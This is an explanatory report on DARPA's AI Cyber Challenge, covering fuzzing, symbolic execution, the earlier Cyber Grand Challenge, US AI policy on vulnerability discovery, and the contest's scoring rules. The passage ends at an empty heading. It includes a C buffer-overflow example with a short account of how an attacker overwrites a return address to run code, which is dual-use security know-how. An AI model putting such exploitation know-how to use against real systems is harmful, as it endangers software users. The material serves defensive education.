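# DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge and AI developers' search for software vulnerabilities

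## What does it take for a machine to find and fix a software vulnerability?

The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) was a contest in which teams built programs to find and repair security flaws in open-source software without human help. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, ran it from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, the equivalent agency for health. The AI developers Anthropic, Google and OpenAI supplied the teams with language models. Seven of the 42 entrants reached the final, which Team Atlanta won in August 2025. *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), the winning team's own report, gives the contest's total prize money as $29.5 million.

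The teams built what DARPA calls cyber reasoning systems (CRSs), programs that find vulnerabilities, prove they exist and repair them without human help. DARPA had used the term in an earlier contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge of 2014 to 2016, and most of the techniques inside a CRS are older than today's language models. It is hard to judge what a language model adds without knowing what those techniques could and could not do before.

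### A mistake in five lines of C

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that an attacker can use to make it do what it should not. Here is one in the programming language C, close to an example that Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues (2018), in *Mechanical Phish*, use in their account of competing in the Cyber Grand Challenge:

```c
void greet(void) {
    char name[20];
    gets(name);
    printf("hello %s\n", name);
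}
```

The second line sets aside 20 bytes of memory for a name. The third copies whatever the user types, up to the end of the line, into that memory without checking whether it fits. "Antonio" fits, but a line of forty letters runs past the end and overwrites whatever lies next to it. This is called a buffer overflow. The overwritten memory includes the return address, which is where the processor continues once `greet` has finished. The processor then jumps to an address made of stray letters, and the program crashes. An attacker who chooses the bytes carefully can instead make the program run the attacker's own code. In the simple memory layout that Shoshitaishvili's team describe, the first 20 bytes can hold a short piece of machine code and the next four its address.

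The usual repair is to replace the third line with `fgets(name, sizeof name, stdin)`, which stops reading when the memory is full. But `fgets` keeps the line break that `gets` drops, so the repaired program prints an extra blank line after its greeting. That is harmless here, but in a program that compares the typed name with a list of accounts, the line break would stop any name from matching and lock everyone out.

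A programmer who reads these five lines sees the mistake quickly. A machine searching for it among millions of other lines works mostly by trial and error. The standard method is fuzzing, which means running a program on very many generated inputs to see which make it fail. Fuzzing needs a harness, a small program that feeds test inputs to one part of a larger program. A harness for `greet` would call the function and give it a block of bytes as the typed line. A harness for an image library would pass the bytes to it as a picture file.

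A fuzzer generates the bytes that a program takes as input. American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), a widely used fuzzer, alters existing inputs, keeps any altered input that makes the program run code it had not run before, and alters those again. Over many rounds, this can produce inputs that the program accepts as valid, without a description of their format.

Many overflows are hard to notice because they don't crash the program. A name of exactly twenty letters, for example, writes only its closing zero byte past the end of the memory, and `greet` may well print its greeting as usual. Developers therefore build the program with a sanitizer, a checking tool that reports errors such as a write outside allotted memory as they happen. The best known sanitizer for C is AddressSanitizer.

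The input that triggers the report is called a proof of vulnerability (PoV). It shows that the mistake is real and that an input can reach it, but not how much an attacker could do with it. The machine must then write a patch, a change to the code meant to remove the vulnerability and keep the program working. To test the patch, the machine rebuilds the program, runs the PoV again and then runs the project's ordinary tests. The ordinary tests are needed because a patch that deleted the whole body of `greet` would pass the PoV check. A patch that passes both checks may still be wrong, since it may block one route to the mistake and leave another open.

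### Open-source code and OSS-Fuzz

Such mistakes spread furthest in open-source software, which anyone may read, copy and build on. David Brumley, whose company won the Cyber Grand Challenge, notes in IEEE Spectrum's *Mayhem, the Machine That Finds Software Vulnerabilities, Then Patches Them* that finished software contains more and more components from open-source projects and other outside suppliers. A mistake in a shared component affects every product that includes it. The standard example is Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL. According to DARPA (2016), it went unnoticed for nearly two and a half years and left about half a million secure web servers open to theft. The maintainers who look after open-source code are often volunteers.

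Google started OSS-Fuzz, a free fuzzing service for open-source projects, in 2016. *Architecture*, a page of the service's documentation, describes how it works. A maintainer or an outside volunteer writes one or more harnesses and supplies instructions for building the project. Google's servers then fuzz the project continuously, and when something fails, they file a report and copy in the project's owners. Once a developer has fixed the bug, the servers check the fix and close the report. The report becomes public 30 days after that check or 90 days after it was filed, whichever comes first.

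Five months after its launch, Google's OSS-Fuzz service was running 10 trillion test inputs a day across 47 projects and had found more than 1,000 bugs, 264 of them potential vulnerabilities, according to Google's *OSS-Fuzz* (2017). By May 2025, the service had helped find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs in 1,000 projects, according to the project's page, also titled *OSS-Fuzz*.

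People still wrote the harnesses and the patches, and a shortage of harnesses sharply limited how much code fuzzing could reach. In *AI-Powered Fuzzing* (2023), Google's OSS-Fuzz team estimated that fuzzing reached only about 30% of a project's code on average, and that more harnesses were probably the best remedy. Writing a full set is a lot of work for a volunteer.

### Where random inputs fail

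Reaching a piece of code is part of the difficulty, because programs reject malformed input early. Many file formats open with a fixed "magic number", and a random guess has about one chance in 4.3 billion of matching one that is four bytes long. If the program compares all four bytes at once, a partly correct guess triggers no new code, so the fuzzer gets no sign that it is close. Shoshitaishvili and his colleagues met harder checks, including programs that printed an equation and waited for the solution.

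Symbolic execution gets past such checks by treating the input as an unknown, collecting the conditions that the program imposes along a path, and solving them. To satisfy Brumley's example condition, x + 5 = 7, a fuzzer tries values until it hits 2, while symbolic execution solves for x. But every branch in the program can split the path in two, and there are soon too many paths for any computer to explore. The tool also needs a model of each system call (a type of request that a program can make to the operating system), and Linux has more than 300. Mayhem, built by Brumley's company, and Mechanical Phish, built by Shoshitaishvili's team, therefore combined symbolic execution with fuzzing. In Mechanical Phish, symbolic execution followed the inputs that AFL had already produced and looked only for new code within reach of them.

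Static analysis examines code without running it. *SoK* (Zhang, Park et al., 2026), a systematic study of AIxCC, lists CodeQL, Semgrep and Infer among the static analysers that the finalists used. Such tools can cover code that no harness reaches, but their weakness is false alarms. A rule that flags every copy into a fixed block of memory would catch `greet`, but it would also flag every copy whose length an earlier line has already checked. Someone then has to review the flagged lines, and the tool supplies no input to prove that any of them is a real bug.

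### The Cyber Grand Challenge

DARPA announced the Cyber Grand Challenge in 2014 to test whether a machine could find and fix software flaws without human help. The contest was a machine-only version of Capture the Flag, a game in which each team defends a computer running the same flawed programs as everyone else's and tries to steal secret data from the others. More than 100 teams signed up. In the qualifying round of June 2015, 28 teams together found flaws in about 100 of 131 programs. Seven teams reached the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016, where their machines competed on a stage, cut off from their builders. Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, an archive of the event, logs 96 rounds over a little more than nine hours.

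Mayhem took first place and $2 million, although it crashed after round 40 and sat out more than half the game. The scoring rules happened to help it. Teams lost a round of defence points whenever they installed a patch, so a machine that did nothing fared better than one might expect. Shoshitaishvili's team, who came third, later recalculated their own score under other strategies. They would have won with 271,506 points if they had patched a program only after they had an exploit for it, and submitting nothing would have earned 255,678, only 6% less. The ranking is therefore a poor guide to which machine was best at finding flaws. Mechanical Phish did best by that measure, with working exploits for 15 of the 82 programs in the final, or under a fifth, against 11 for the next best machine.

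Mayhem then played against people in the annual Capture the Flag tournament at DEF CON, a large hacker convention. The organisers had adopted the rules and program format of DARPA's contest that year, so Mayhem had the advantage of a familiar format. It finished last of 15 teams. LegitBS's *2016 DEF CON CTF Final Scores* (2016), the organisers' own record, gives it 72,047 points against the winners' 113,555, and notes that it was ahead of human teams many times during the tournament. Mike Walker, who ran the programme for DARPA, had predicted roughly this result.

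Shellphish, the group behind Mechanical Phish, had also qualified for the same tournament with a human team, and it let its machine use the inputs that team members typed while exploring each program. The machine had been limited at least partly by a lack of good starting inputs, and the human ones led it deep into code it could not have reached unaided. More than half the vulnerabilities the combined team found came from the machine working this way.

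DARPA had made the task easier than it is with ordinary software. The programs ran on DECREE, an operating system written for the contest, with seven system calls and no means of opening a file. Most of the programs were small, and nearly all were compiled without the optimisations that make code hard to analyse. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues compared the systems to the first self-driving cars, which had raced in a desert and would have done badly in a city. They also doubted that their tool for rewriting programs would work satisfactorily on large ones.

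Automated search for vulnerabilities had progressed further than this suggests. Brumley reports that in 2014 his group ran Mayhem's technology on every program in Debian, a version of Linux, and in less than a week found nearly 14,000 distinct vulnerabilities, 250 of them new. The count comes from the company that sells Mayhem, but it concerns real software.

The repair methods were much less useful outside the contest because of what it accepted as a patch. Teams had only binaries, the machine code that a computer runs, and not the source code that programmers write. Mechanical Phish added generic protections to each binary without using any knowledge of the particular flaw. It also added instructions to freeze rivals' analysis tools, and a back door in case another team reused its work. No maintainer could accept such a change. In early 2019 Brumley wrote that his company's service mostly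 pointed out problems for human experts to fix.

### What a language model could add by 2023

Language models can work on source code because it is text. Google's 2023 experiment used one to address the shortage of harnesses. One tool picked out code that fuzzing seldom reached, and a second asked a language model to write a harness for it. The second tool then ran the harness and measured how much new code it covered. If the harness failed to compile, the error messages went back to the model for another attempt. At first, none compiled. After the engineers reworked their prompts, coverage rose by 1.5% to 31%, depending on the project. In tinyxml2, a small library for reading XML files, it rose from 38% of lines to 69%, an improvement that Google estimated would have taken a person at least a day.

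Using a harness written by the model, a fuzzer rediscovered a publicly known vulnerability in OpenSSL, in code that fuzzing had never covered. Google's *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024) later reported a previously unknown flaw in OpenSSL and counted it among the first that language models had found in critical software. "Found" overstates the model's role, since it wrote the harness and the fuzzer did the searching.

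A model could also help a fuzzer get past the checks that stop random inputs. After reading the code that parses a file, it can often work out the expected format and write a valid sample, including the magic number, for the fuzzer to start from. Shellphish's players had done much the same for their machine in 2016, and Zhang and colleagues found that six of the seven AIxCC finalists later used models for this. A model can also read a line that a static analyser has flagged and judge whether an earlier line makes it safe, though it may be wrong.

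The largest change that models could bring was perhaps in patching. A model can propose a repair for the specific mistake, written in the maintainers' own programming language, which the generic hardening of 2016 did not do. Patching is also riskier than writing harnesses. The machine can easily discard a bad harness because it fails to compile or reaches no new code, but a bad patch may stop the crash, pass all the project's tests and still break something they don't cover.

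## Why did the US government bring AI developers into the contest in 2023?

The White House announced the AI Cyber Challenge on 9 August 2023 at Black Hat USA, a computer security conference in Las Vegas. Officials wanted AI developers in the contest partly because the teams needed language models, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI owned what the White House called "some of the most powerful AI systems in the world". The contest also fit the administration's wider AI policy, which was to get companies to manage the risks of their models and to put the models to public use. The launch statement refers to voluntary commitments that seven companies, including these four, had made the month before.

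Three officials explained the contest to reporters: Arati Prabhakar, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy; Anne Neuberger, deputy national security adviser for cyber and emerging technology; and Perri Adams, the DARPA programme manager who created the contest. According to VentureBeat, Prabhakar said the White House had asked DARPA to work on AI for cybersecurity.

### Prizes, tracks and promises

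DARPA (2023) justified the contest by arguing that attackers have more targets as software spreads through banks, public utilities and the rest of modern life. It considered critical infrastructure especially exposed because defenders had no tools that could secure systems on that scale. Most of the code in question is open source, and DARPA cited a Linux Foundation estimate that open-source software is part of roughly 80% of modern software stacks, the layers of code that make up a product. Neuberger told FedScoop that the government also looked forward to applying the winners' work across its own agencies.

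The contest offered $18.5 million in prizes, including $4 million for the winner, according to Axios' *U.S. taps cyber pros to develop AI cybersecurity tools* (2023). The White House put the total at almost $20 million. Teams could enter on one of two tracks. For the Funded Track, DARPA would select up to seven small businesses and give each $1 million towards the first phase, as Roll Call reported in *Defense agency holds contest for AI tools to boost cybersecurity* (2023). Teams on the Open Track would register on the contest's website and fund themselves. A qualifying event in spring 2024 would reduce the field to at most 20 teams. Up to five would advance from a semifinal at the DEF CON hacker convention that August to a final a year later. Each of them would receive $2 million at the semifinal, according to Nextgov's *DARPA’s massive defensive AI challenge begins in December* (2023).

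The four companies promised their technology and expertise, but the launch statements included no figure for either. In December 2023, DARPA announced that the companies would give teams credits for language models and computing resources and would help design the challenges. ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*, published after the final, lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as the donors of model credits. According to the same account, Microsoft gave credits for Azure, its cloud computing service, at the semifinal and advised organisers and teams throughout.

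A fifth organisation, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), joined as an adviser. OpenSSF, a project of the Linux Foundation, agreed to help make the challenges realistic. The White House also expected it to make sure the winning code was put into use quickly. That plan required the code to be public, and Adams told reporters that DARPA would ask prize winners to make their systems widely available free of charge.

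### Changes before the semifinal

DARPA revised the plan four months after the launch, in *AI Cyber Challenge Opens Registration, Adds $4 Million in Prizes* (2023). It merged the qualifying event into the semifinal, so teams had from March to July 2024 to build their systems. It also replaced the Funded Track with a Small Business Track, whose winners would each receive a $1 million prize, and raised the number of finalists from five to seven.

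The announced total rose to $29.5 million, mostly because it now included $7 million that the government had promised small businesses in August but left out of the prize total. The only new money was $4 million for two more finalists. The prizes listed on DARPA's contest website are $2 million for each of seven finalists and then $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million for the top three, or $22.5 million in all. The seven small-business awards bring the sum to $29.5 million.

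In March 2024, DARPA (2024) named the seven small businesses. A panel of government experts had judged their written proposals on feasibility, technical soundness and plans for open-source release. The seven included Shellphish, which had built Mechanical Phish for the Cyber Grand Challenge, and Trail of Bits, a New York security company that later finished second in the final. Businesses that were not chosen entered the Open Track automatically.

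The health agency ARPA-H joined the contest on 21 March 2024 and added $20 million (DARPA, 2024). The money was to reward the best teams and adapt their systems to medical devices, hospital computers and biotech equipment, but it did not change the three top prizes. A week earlier, the US health department had announced an investigation into a cyberattack on Change Healthcare, a company that processes medical payments. ARPA-H's director, Renee Wegrzyn, argued that off-the-shelf software tools were failing to protect patients' data and access to care.

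### The voluntary commitments of July 2023

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight commitments, two of which concern hacking. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out all eight in full.

In the first commitment, the companies promised to have their own staff and outsiders "red-team" their models, which means testing a system by attacking it or trying to misuse it. The text lists five areas that deserve significant attention, from biological and chemical weapons to bias. One of them, "Cyber capabilities", covers how a model can aid "vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use". The same sentence also says that these capabilities "could also have useful defensive applications" and that a company may have good reason to build them in. None of the other four areas has a similar qualification.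 The companies and the White House therefore treated finding vulnerabilities both as a danger to test for and as a feature that a developer might reasonably sell.

The eighth commitment is to support AI systems that help with society's greatest challenges. Its examples are climate change, early cancer detection and "combating cyber threats". The contest gave four of the signatories an early chance to act on this commitment, although the White House did not explicitly make that connection when it cited the commitments in August 2023. Google came closer to making it in *Supporting competitors for DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge*, a post about the August 2024 semifinal, which noted that the event came soon after the commitments' anniversary.

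The White House had no stated means of enforcing these promises, and the parts about particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, which the text says included GPT-4 and Claude 2. The models that a team could have used on the day of the launch were therefore exempt. A second version that autumn, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), again lists vulnerability discovery among the things to test for, but it narrows the duty slightly by asking for attention to each area only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case".

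### What officials wrote and said in August

The written launch statements are about defence. According to the White House, the contest would help identify and fix vulnerabilities and would demonstrate the potential benefits of AI. In DARPA's release, Adams refers to promising new capabilities, "when used responsibly", and to "automatically defending critical software at scale". The word "responsibly" hints at irresponsible uses, but neither text describes any or includes the term "dual-use", the usual label for a skill or tool that serves both defence and attack.

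Officials were more direct when they spoke to journalists. *White House launches AI-based contest to secure government systems from hacks* (Siddiqui, Reuters, 2023) quoted Neuberger as saying that malicious actors were "already using AI to accelerate identifying vulnerabilities or build malicious software". In Roll Call's account of the press briefing, an unnamed administration official said the same of criminals and spies, and added that the contest was meant to "catalyze a larger community of defenders". Security Boulevard's *DARPA AI Cyber Challenge Part of White House Plan* (2023) opened by saying that AI can obviously serve "miscreants and defenders alike".

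Officials did not say outright that the contest's own systems might help an attacker. In the quotations above, they treat attackers' AI and defenders' AI as separate. Neuberger came closest to connecting the two when she told the briefing that the contest would strengthen defence "by being able to quickly exploit and fix software vulnerabilities", which makes exploiting flaws, as attackers do, part of the defender's work. DARPA hoped the winning systems would be given away, but the reports by Roll Call, Axios and Reuters do not record anyone asking what attackers might do with them.

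VentureBeat quoted Adams's remarks that day as "keep the offense one step ahead", which is probably a mistake. SC Media's *DARPA sponsors competition for AI innovation and cybersecurity* (2023) quotes her Black Hat speech as "keep defenses one step ahead", and only that version fits a defensive contest and the rest of what she said.

The launch statement also mentions a public test of several language models at DEF CON, which began later that week. Prabhakar expected thousands of people to take part over two and a half days, according to an agency report on SpaceWar. Participants were looking for weaknesses in the models themselves. Measuring how well a model finds weaknesses in other software is a different task, though people call both red-teaming.

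### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), on 30 October 2023. Three passages in the order deal with finding vulnerabilities.

The phrase "dual-use" first appears in the definition of a "dual-use foundation model". This is a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It must also perform very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify to do so. One example is a model that enables powerful attacks through "automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation against a wide range of potential targets". Despite the name, the definition lists only harmful uses. It depends on what a model can do, whatever its developer intends, and a model meets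 it even if the developer has added safeguards against misuse. A model that was very good at finding and proving vulnerabilities for defenders might therefore well have qualified.

Biden then directed the Secretary of Commerce to make developers of such models give the government the results of their red-team tests. He used the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance for these tests. Until then, companies had to include the results of any tests they had run on a short list of subjects, one of which was "the discovery of software vulnerabilities and development of associated exploits". A company that had run no such test had no result to hand over, so the order did not yet require developers to measure their models' hacking skill. The provisional threshold was also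 high, at more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetical operations in training, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

A later section, on critical infrastructure and cybersecurity, covers the defensive use. In it, Biden gave the Secretaries of Defense and Homeland Security 180 days to complete pilot projects that used AI, "such as large-language models", to help find and repair vulnerabilities in important government software. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran Homeland Security's pilot from late 2023 to early 2024. According to CISA, the pilot examined whether detection products that use AI find vulnerabilities more effectively than those that do not.

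The order treats the same skill as both a danger and a defence, but in separate sections with different officials in charge of each. The July commitments state the dual-use point more plainly, in a single sentence about a single capability. The order went further in being the first of these texts to place a legal duty on developers.

The summary that the White House published with the order, *President Biden Issues Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), mentions the contest itself. It describes a programme to develop AI tools that find and fix vulnerabilities, "building on the Biden-Harris Administration's ongoing AI Cyber Challenge", and refers to AI's "potentially game-changing cyber capabilities". The summary, too, presents the contest as a defensive measure, and lists it several items away from the duty to share test results.

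President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than fifteen months after it was issued. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 brought back some of its tasks in similar form, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The paper interprets the newer order as treating advanced AI systems as potential dual-use tools.

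Before the White House announced the contest, all four companies had promised to test whether new models could help find vulnerabilities, and had acknowledged that finding them also has defensive value. The contest therefore did not introduce developers to the idea that hacking skill is dual-use and should be measured, though it may have influenced their safety policies later.

### The case that automation favours defenders

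Adams told reporters that defenders were "tasked with protecting really a daunting maze of technology" without tools to match its scale. Michael Brown, who worked on the Trail of Bits system, later described the same imbalance in DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025), a podcast episode about the final. He said that defenders have to protect everything all the time, while an attacker has to be right only once. If a machine could search and repair code cheaply enough, defenders could cover more code than any team of people could. Adams also wanted the systems to fit into ordinary software development, so that developers could find mistakes before attackers had a working product to target.

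Automation also makes it easier for attackers to search for vulnerabilities, so scale alone doesn't give defenders an advantage. Andrew Carney, who succeeded Adams as programme manager and held the same post at ARPA-H, emphasised repairing flaws. He said in the podcast that he had spent most of his career on finding vulnerabilities automatically and thought such work was great, but that "patching is where we really change the game". People could not repair flaws fast enough. Before the final, he had told DARPA that he was looking for systems that "can give software defenders an edge when it comes to outpacing adversaries".

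Carney's version of the argument is better. Attackers don't need to write patches, so a machine that writes good ones mostly helps defenders. But the benefit depends on maintainers accepting the patches and users installing them. Until they do, attackers can use a published patch to find the weakness in the old version. The organisers planned to help with adoption, through OpenSSF and later with ARPA-H's money, but in 2023 they could only hope that it would be quick.

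Adams had seen part of this difficulty. In September 2023 she was also starting a second programme, Intelligent Generation of Tools for Security (INGOTS), to help developers pick out the serious vulnerabilities that hackers would exploit. She explained in Federal News Network's *Cyber Leaders Exchange 2023* (2023) that automated tools had become better at finding flaws, and that the need to sort through their findings, which she compared to sifting a lot of dirt for a few nuggets in mining, had grown as well.

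### Doubts about the models

On the same occasion, which MeriTalk dates to 14 September 2023, Adams said that language models had found some vulnerabilities but also raised many false alarms, and that "significant progress" was still needed. She expected that teams would have to combine models with program analysis, which includes older techniques such as symbolic execution and static analysis, and she thought that working out how to do this would be one of their core problems. At Black Hat she had already warned that there was "no silver bullet" and that "AI is not enough".

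In January 2024, Trail of Bits, one of the competitors, praised the contest in *Our thoughts on AIxCC's competition format* (2024) as far more realistic than the Cyber Grand Challenge, because teams would work on real software in several programming languages and have its source code. The company hoped the emphasis on AI would encourage new approaches to problems that conventional analysis could not solve. When DARPA asked for comments on the scoring and a sample challenge, the company also raised concerns.

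Kathleen Fisher, who directed the DARPA office responsible for the contest, recalled in the 2025 podcast that the competitors had started out "pretty skeptical" about AI and had expected traditional program analysis to win. She was speaking after a final that DARPA regarded as a triumph, and a story about sceptics changing their minds made its contest look good. But the competitors' expectation was reasonable in 2023, when Adams herself said the models got things wrong "quite a bit".

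## How did the contest test and score the systems?

DARPA tested the systems in a semifinal in August 2024 and a final in the summer of 2025. In each round, every team received the same real software with new vulnerabilities added, and the systems worked on it without human help. The organisers rewrote the scoring between the rounds, partly because the semifinal gave no credit for repairing a vulnerability that another team had found.

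### The semifinal of August 2024

DARPA (2024) built the semifinal on five widely used open-source projects. Three are written in C: the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), the web server Nginx, and the database SQLite3. Jenkins, a server that automates software builds, and Apache Tika, which extracts text from documents, are written in Java.

Sources differ on the number of competitors. Zhang et al. and Kim et al. both give 42 entrants, but DARPA received "nearly 40" systems, and Trail of Bits (2024) counts 39 competitors. Three entrants probably never submitted a system, though none of these sources explains the gap.

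According to DARPA's *AIxCC Semifinal Competition (ASC) Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2024), each project came as a repository with an artificial history. One large commit (a recorded change to the code) contained most of the project, and a series of commits prepared by the organisers followed. Some of these were harmless, and others introduced one vulnerability each. Only the commits in this series were in scope.

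To score for finding a vulnerability, a system had to submit a PoV and name both the commit that introduced the vulnerability and the sanitizer that would report it. DARPA called the last two a "proof of understanding". This requirement presumably stopped a system from scoring for a crash it had found by chance and could not explain. To score for a repair, the system had to submit a patch for a vulnerability it had already proved. The scoring server then reported whether the patched program compiled, but not whether the patch worked.

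The semifinal score combined discoveries and repairs as follows:

team score = D × A × [α log<sub>10</sub>(1 + V/α) + βR]

V is the number of vulnerabilities a system proved, R is the number it repaired, and α and β are constants that set their weight. Because of the logarithm, each discovery added less than the one before, while every repair added the same amount. DARPA emphasised repair so that people would be more willing to adopt the systems after the contest. The diversity multiplier, D, rose from 1 towards 2 as a system found and repaired more kinds of flaw. The accuracy multiplier, A, fell as rejected submissions, which included duplicates, accumulated. Trail of Bits noted at the time that a draft of the rules had also included a small bonus for patches that passed a linter, a tool that checks coding style. The organisers dropped the bonus to keep teams focused on finding and fixing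 vulnerabilities.

Each system ran on three machines with 64 virtual processors each and had no internet access. It could reach language models only through the organisers' proxy. Teams could not use models they had trained or tuned themselves, because DARPA wanted to learn what the AI developers' general models could do.

Zhang and colleagues identify two faults in this design. First, a system needed its own PoV before it could submit a patch, so one that was good at writing patches but poor at finding vulnerabilities had few chances to show it. The organisers fixed this in the final by letting teams submit patches without a PoV and testing each patch against every team's PoVs. Second, every project needed a lot of separate engineering to fit the contest. For the final, the organisers switched to projects in OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service, which come with harnesses and build instructions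 in a common format.

### The tasks of the final

Starting in April 2025, the finalists went through three unscored exhibition rounds before the final. The first had two tasks, with 48 hours for each. The third, in June, had 30 tasks and the same time limits as the final. The teams and the organisers used these rounds to find faults in their software.

The scored round opened on 26 June 2025 and ran for about 143 hours, in seven phases. Under DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), the organisers were to cut off the teams' access to their own cloud accounts when the round opened. From then on, no team member could restart a crashed system or stop one that was wasting money.

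The systems received 48 scored tasks from 24 OSS-Fuzz projects, 14 in C and ten in Java. The projects ranged in size from libexif, a 16,000-line library that reads data embedded in photographs, to the network analyser Wireshark, which has 4.9 million lines. Some had a single harness, while nDPI, a library for identifying network traffic, had 55. Five further tasks had no harness and did not count towards the score. Zhang and colleagues, who worked from the official competition database, count 53 tasks in all, while Kim and colleagues list 55.

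The contest used two kinds of task, which imitated different stages of a developer's work. In a full scan, which corresponded to a new release, a system had 12 hours to search the whole codebase. In a delta scan, which corresponded to a proposed change, it had six hours to find vulnerabilities that the change had introduced or exposed. An exposed vulnerability could be in old code. For example, if a change switched on a dormant feature, a flaw in that feature counted because an input could now reach it. There were 16 full scans and 32 delta scans, and a system might have to work on eight tasks at once.

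The scored tasks contained 63 vulnerabilities that the organisers knew about, 40 in C and 23 in Java. They covered 34 kinds of flaw, including memory errors, injected commands and file paths that escape their intended folder. Zhang and colleagues also report eight tasks with no planted vulnerability, used only to search for zero-days. That figure may cover only delta scans, since their list of projects also includes seven full scans with no planted vulnerability.

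A weakness of the delta scans was that a system could in principle have used size alone to tell which changes contained a planted vulnerability. Changes with one were between 163 and 1,407 lines long, while those without one ran from about 3,200 lines to more than a million.

During the round, the organisers also sent out 13 alerts in the Static Analysis Results Interchange Format (SARIF), a standard format for static analysers' reports. An alert might flag a particular line of a file as allowing a buffer overflow. Eight of the alerts were right and five were wrong, and the systems had to tell them apart without a PoV, a task that would otherwise take a maintainer a lot of reading.

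### Budgets

Each team could spend $50,000 on language models and $85,000 on Microsoft's Azure cloud during the scored round, a total of about $2,500 for each of the 53 tasks. Submissions made after a system exhausted either budget earned no points. Spending did not otherwise affect the score.

Kim and colleagues report that each team received $100,000 in Azure resources for development, plus $50,000 in model credits from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Teams could pay for more model use themselves. The three AI companies also cap how much text a customer can send to a model each minute. Anthropic's standard cap was too low for running eight tasks at once, so the organisers negotiated an increase of more than fourfold.

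Unlike in the semifinal, teams could also train or tune their own models, as long as they released them and the organisers could reproduce them.

### Why the organisers planted new vulnerabilities

Language models are trained on enormous amounts of public text, including source code, bug reports and the corresponding patches. If a contest used vulnerabilities that were already public, a model might recognise one from its training data and reproduce the published fix. A correct answer would then be weak evidence of how the system would perform on code with unknown flaws.

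The organisers therefore wrote most of the vulnerabilities themselves. In the semifinal, fewer than a third of the planted vulnerabilities could derive from existing flaws. In the final, most were new but inspired by publicly known flaws, and a few were zero-days that the organisers had found while preparing the tasks. The rules for the final also prohibited teams from comparing a task's code with the public version of the project, which would have immediately exposed the planted lines, and from training a model to serve as a lookup table of likely answers. Teams in the semifinal could make such comparisons, but the organisers had altered the code and its history to make them less useful.

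Planting vulnerabilities also let the organisers measure what share of them each system missed. They could not have measured this with an unmodified program such as Wireshark, because nobody knows how many undiscovered vulnerabilities it contains.

This protection was incomplete, because a model could still have seen the old flaw that inspired a new one and had probably read much of the surrounding project. That familiarity would help it equally in real use, so it distorts the result less than a memorised answer would. A more serious worry is that planted flaws may not resemble natural ones. Zhang and colleagues mention at least three that were back doors, which a system could repair by deleting them. Unlike real mistakes, these were labelled with the word "flag", as in a hacking game. The zero-days that systems found by themselves earned the same points. They are better evidence of how the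 systems handle natural flaws, although there is no answer key for them.

### The points

A team's total in the final was the sum of its task scores. On each task, a system could make four kinds of submission.

| Submission | Points | What earned them |
|---|---|---|
| PoV | 1 to 2 | An input that reliably crashes the program through one of its harnesses |
| Patch | 3 to 6 | A change that fully repairs at least one vulnerability and passes the functional tests |
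| Alert assessment | 0.5 to 1 | A correct verdict on a SARIF alert |
| Bundle | −7 to +7 | A correct link between submissions that concern the same vulnerability |

According to Zhang and colleagues, the weights estimate how much work each submission saves a developer. A PoV shows only that a problem exists, while a patch offers a solution.

The PoV, patch and alert ranges come from a time factor, which starts at 1 and falls steadily to 0.5 at the deadline:

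time factor = 0.5 + (time left) / (2 × total time)

A PoV is worth 2 points, a patch 6 and an alert assessment 1, each multiplied by this factor. Timing for an alert assessment starts when the organisers send the alert.

The test for patches was stricter than in the semifinal. After the deadline, the organisers grouped all the PoVs that exploited the same underlying vulnerability, including their own, and a patch had to stop every PoV in the group. Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup* (2025) interprets this as an incentive to correct the root cause rather than filter out one crashing input. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) points out that the rule also made teams compete indirectly, because an unusual PoV from one team could defeat another team's patch and lower that team's accuracy.

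A bundle links submissions that a system claims belong together, such as a PoV and the patch that repairs the flaw it shows, so that a maintainer doesn't have to match them up. A correct bundle of a PoV and a patch earns half their combined value, up to 4 points, and adding the right alert earns 3 more. If any link is wrong, the bundle's value is deducted instead. Zhang and colleagues give the largest deduction as 7 points, but DARPA's guide sets the alert bonus to zero in a wrong bundle, which, read literally, limits the deduction to 4.

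Finally, an accuracy multiplier A scales the total for the task:

task score = A × (PoVs + patches + alert assessments + bundles)

A = 1 − (1 − r)<sup>4</sup>

Here r is the share of a system's submissions on that task that were accurate. The fourth power keeps the penalty very small when most submissions are accurate and makes it large when few are. At 90% accuracy a system loses 0.01% of its score on the task. It loses 6% at 50% accuracy and 13% at 40%, the two figures that Zhang and colleagues report. At 25% it loses 32%, and at 10% about two-thirds. The organisers intended the curve to leave room for experiment while making it pointless to guess in bulk.

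Inaccurate submissions included PoVs that did not reproduce a crash, patches that did not compile or repaired nothing, wrong verdicts on alerts, wrong bundles, redundant patches, and earlier versions of patches that the system had since replaced. Duplicate PoVs carried no penalty except through the time factor, because only the latest one scored. A patch that compiled but failed the functional tests did not lower accuracy either. DARPA reasoned that developers routinely revise their patches after a failed test, and that a system might be unable to run the tests itself.

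### One task, scored three ways

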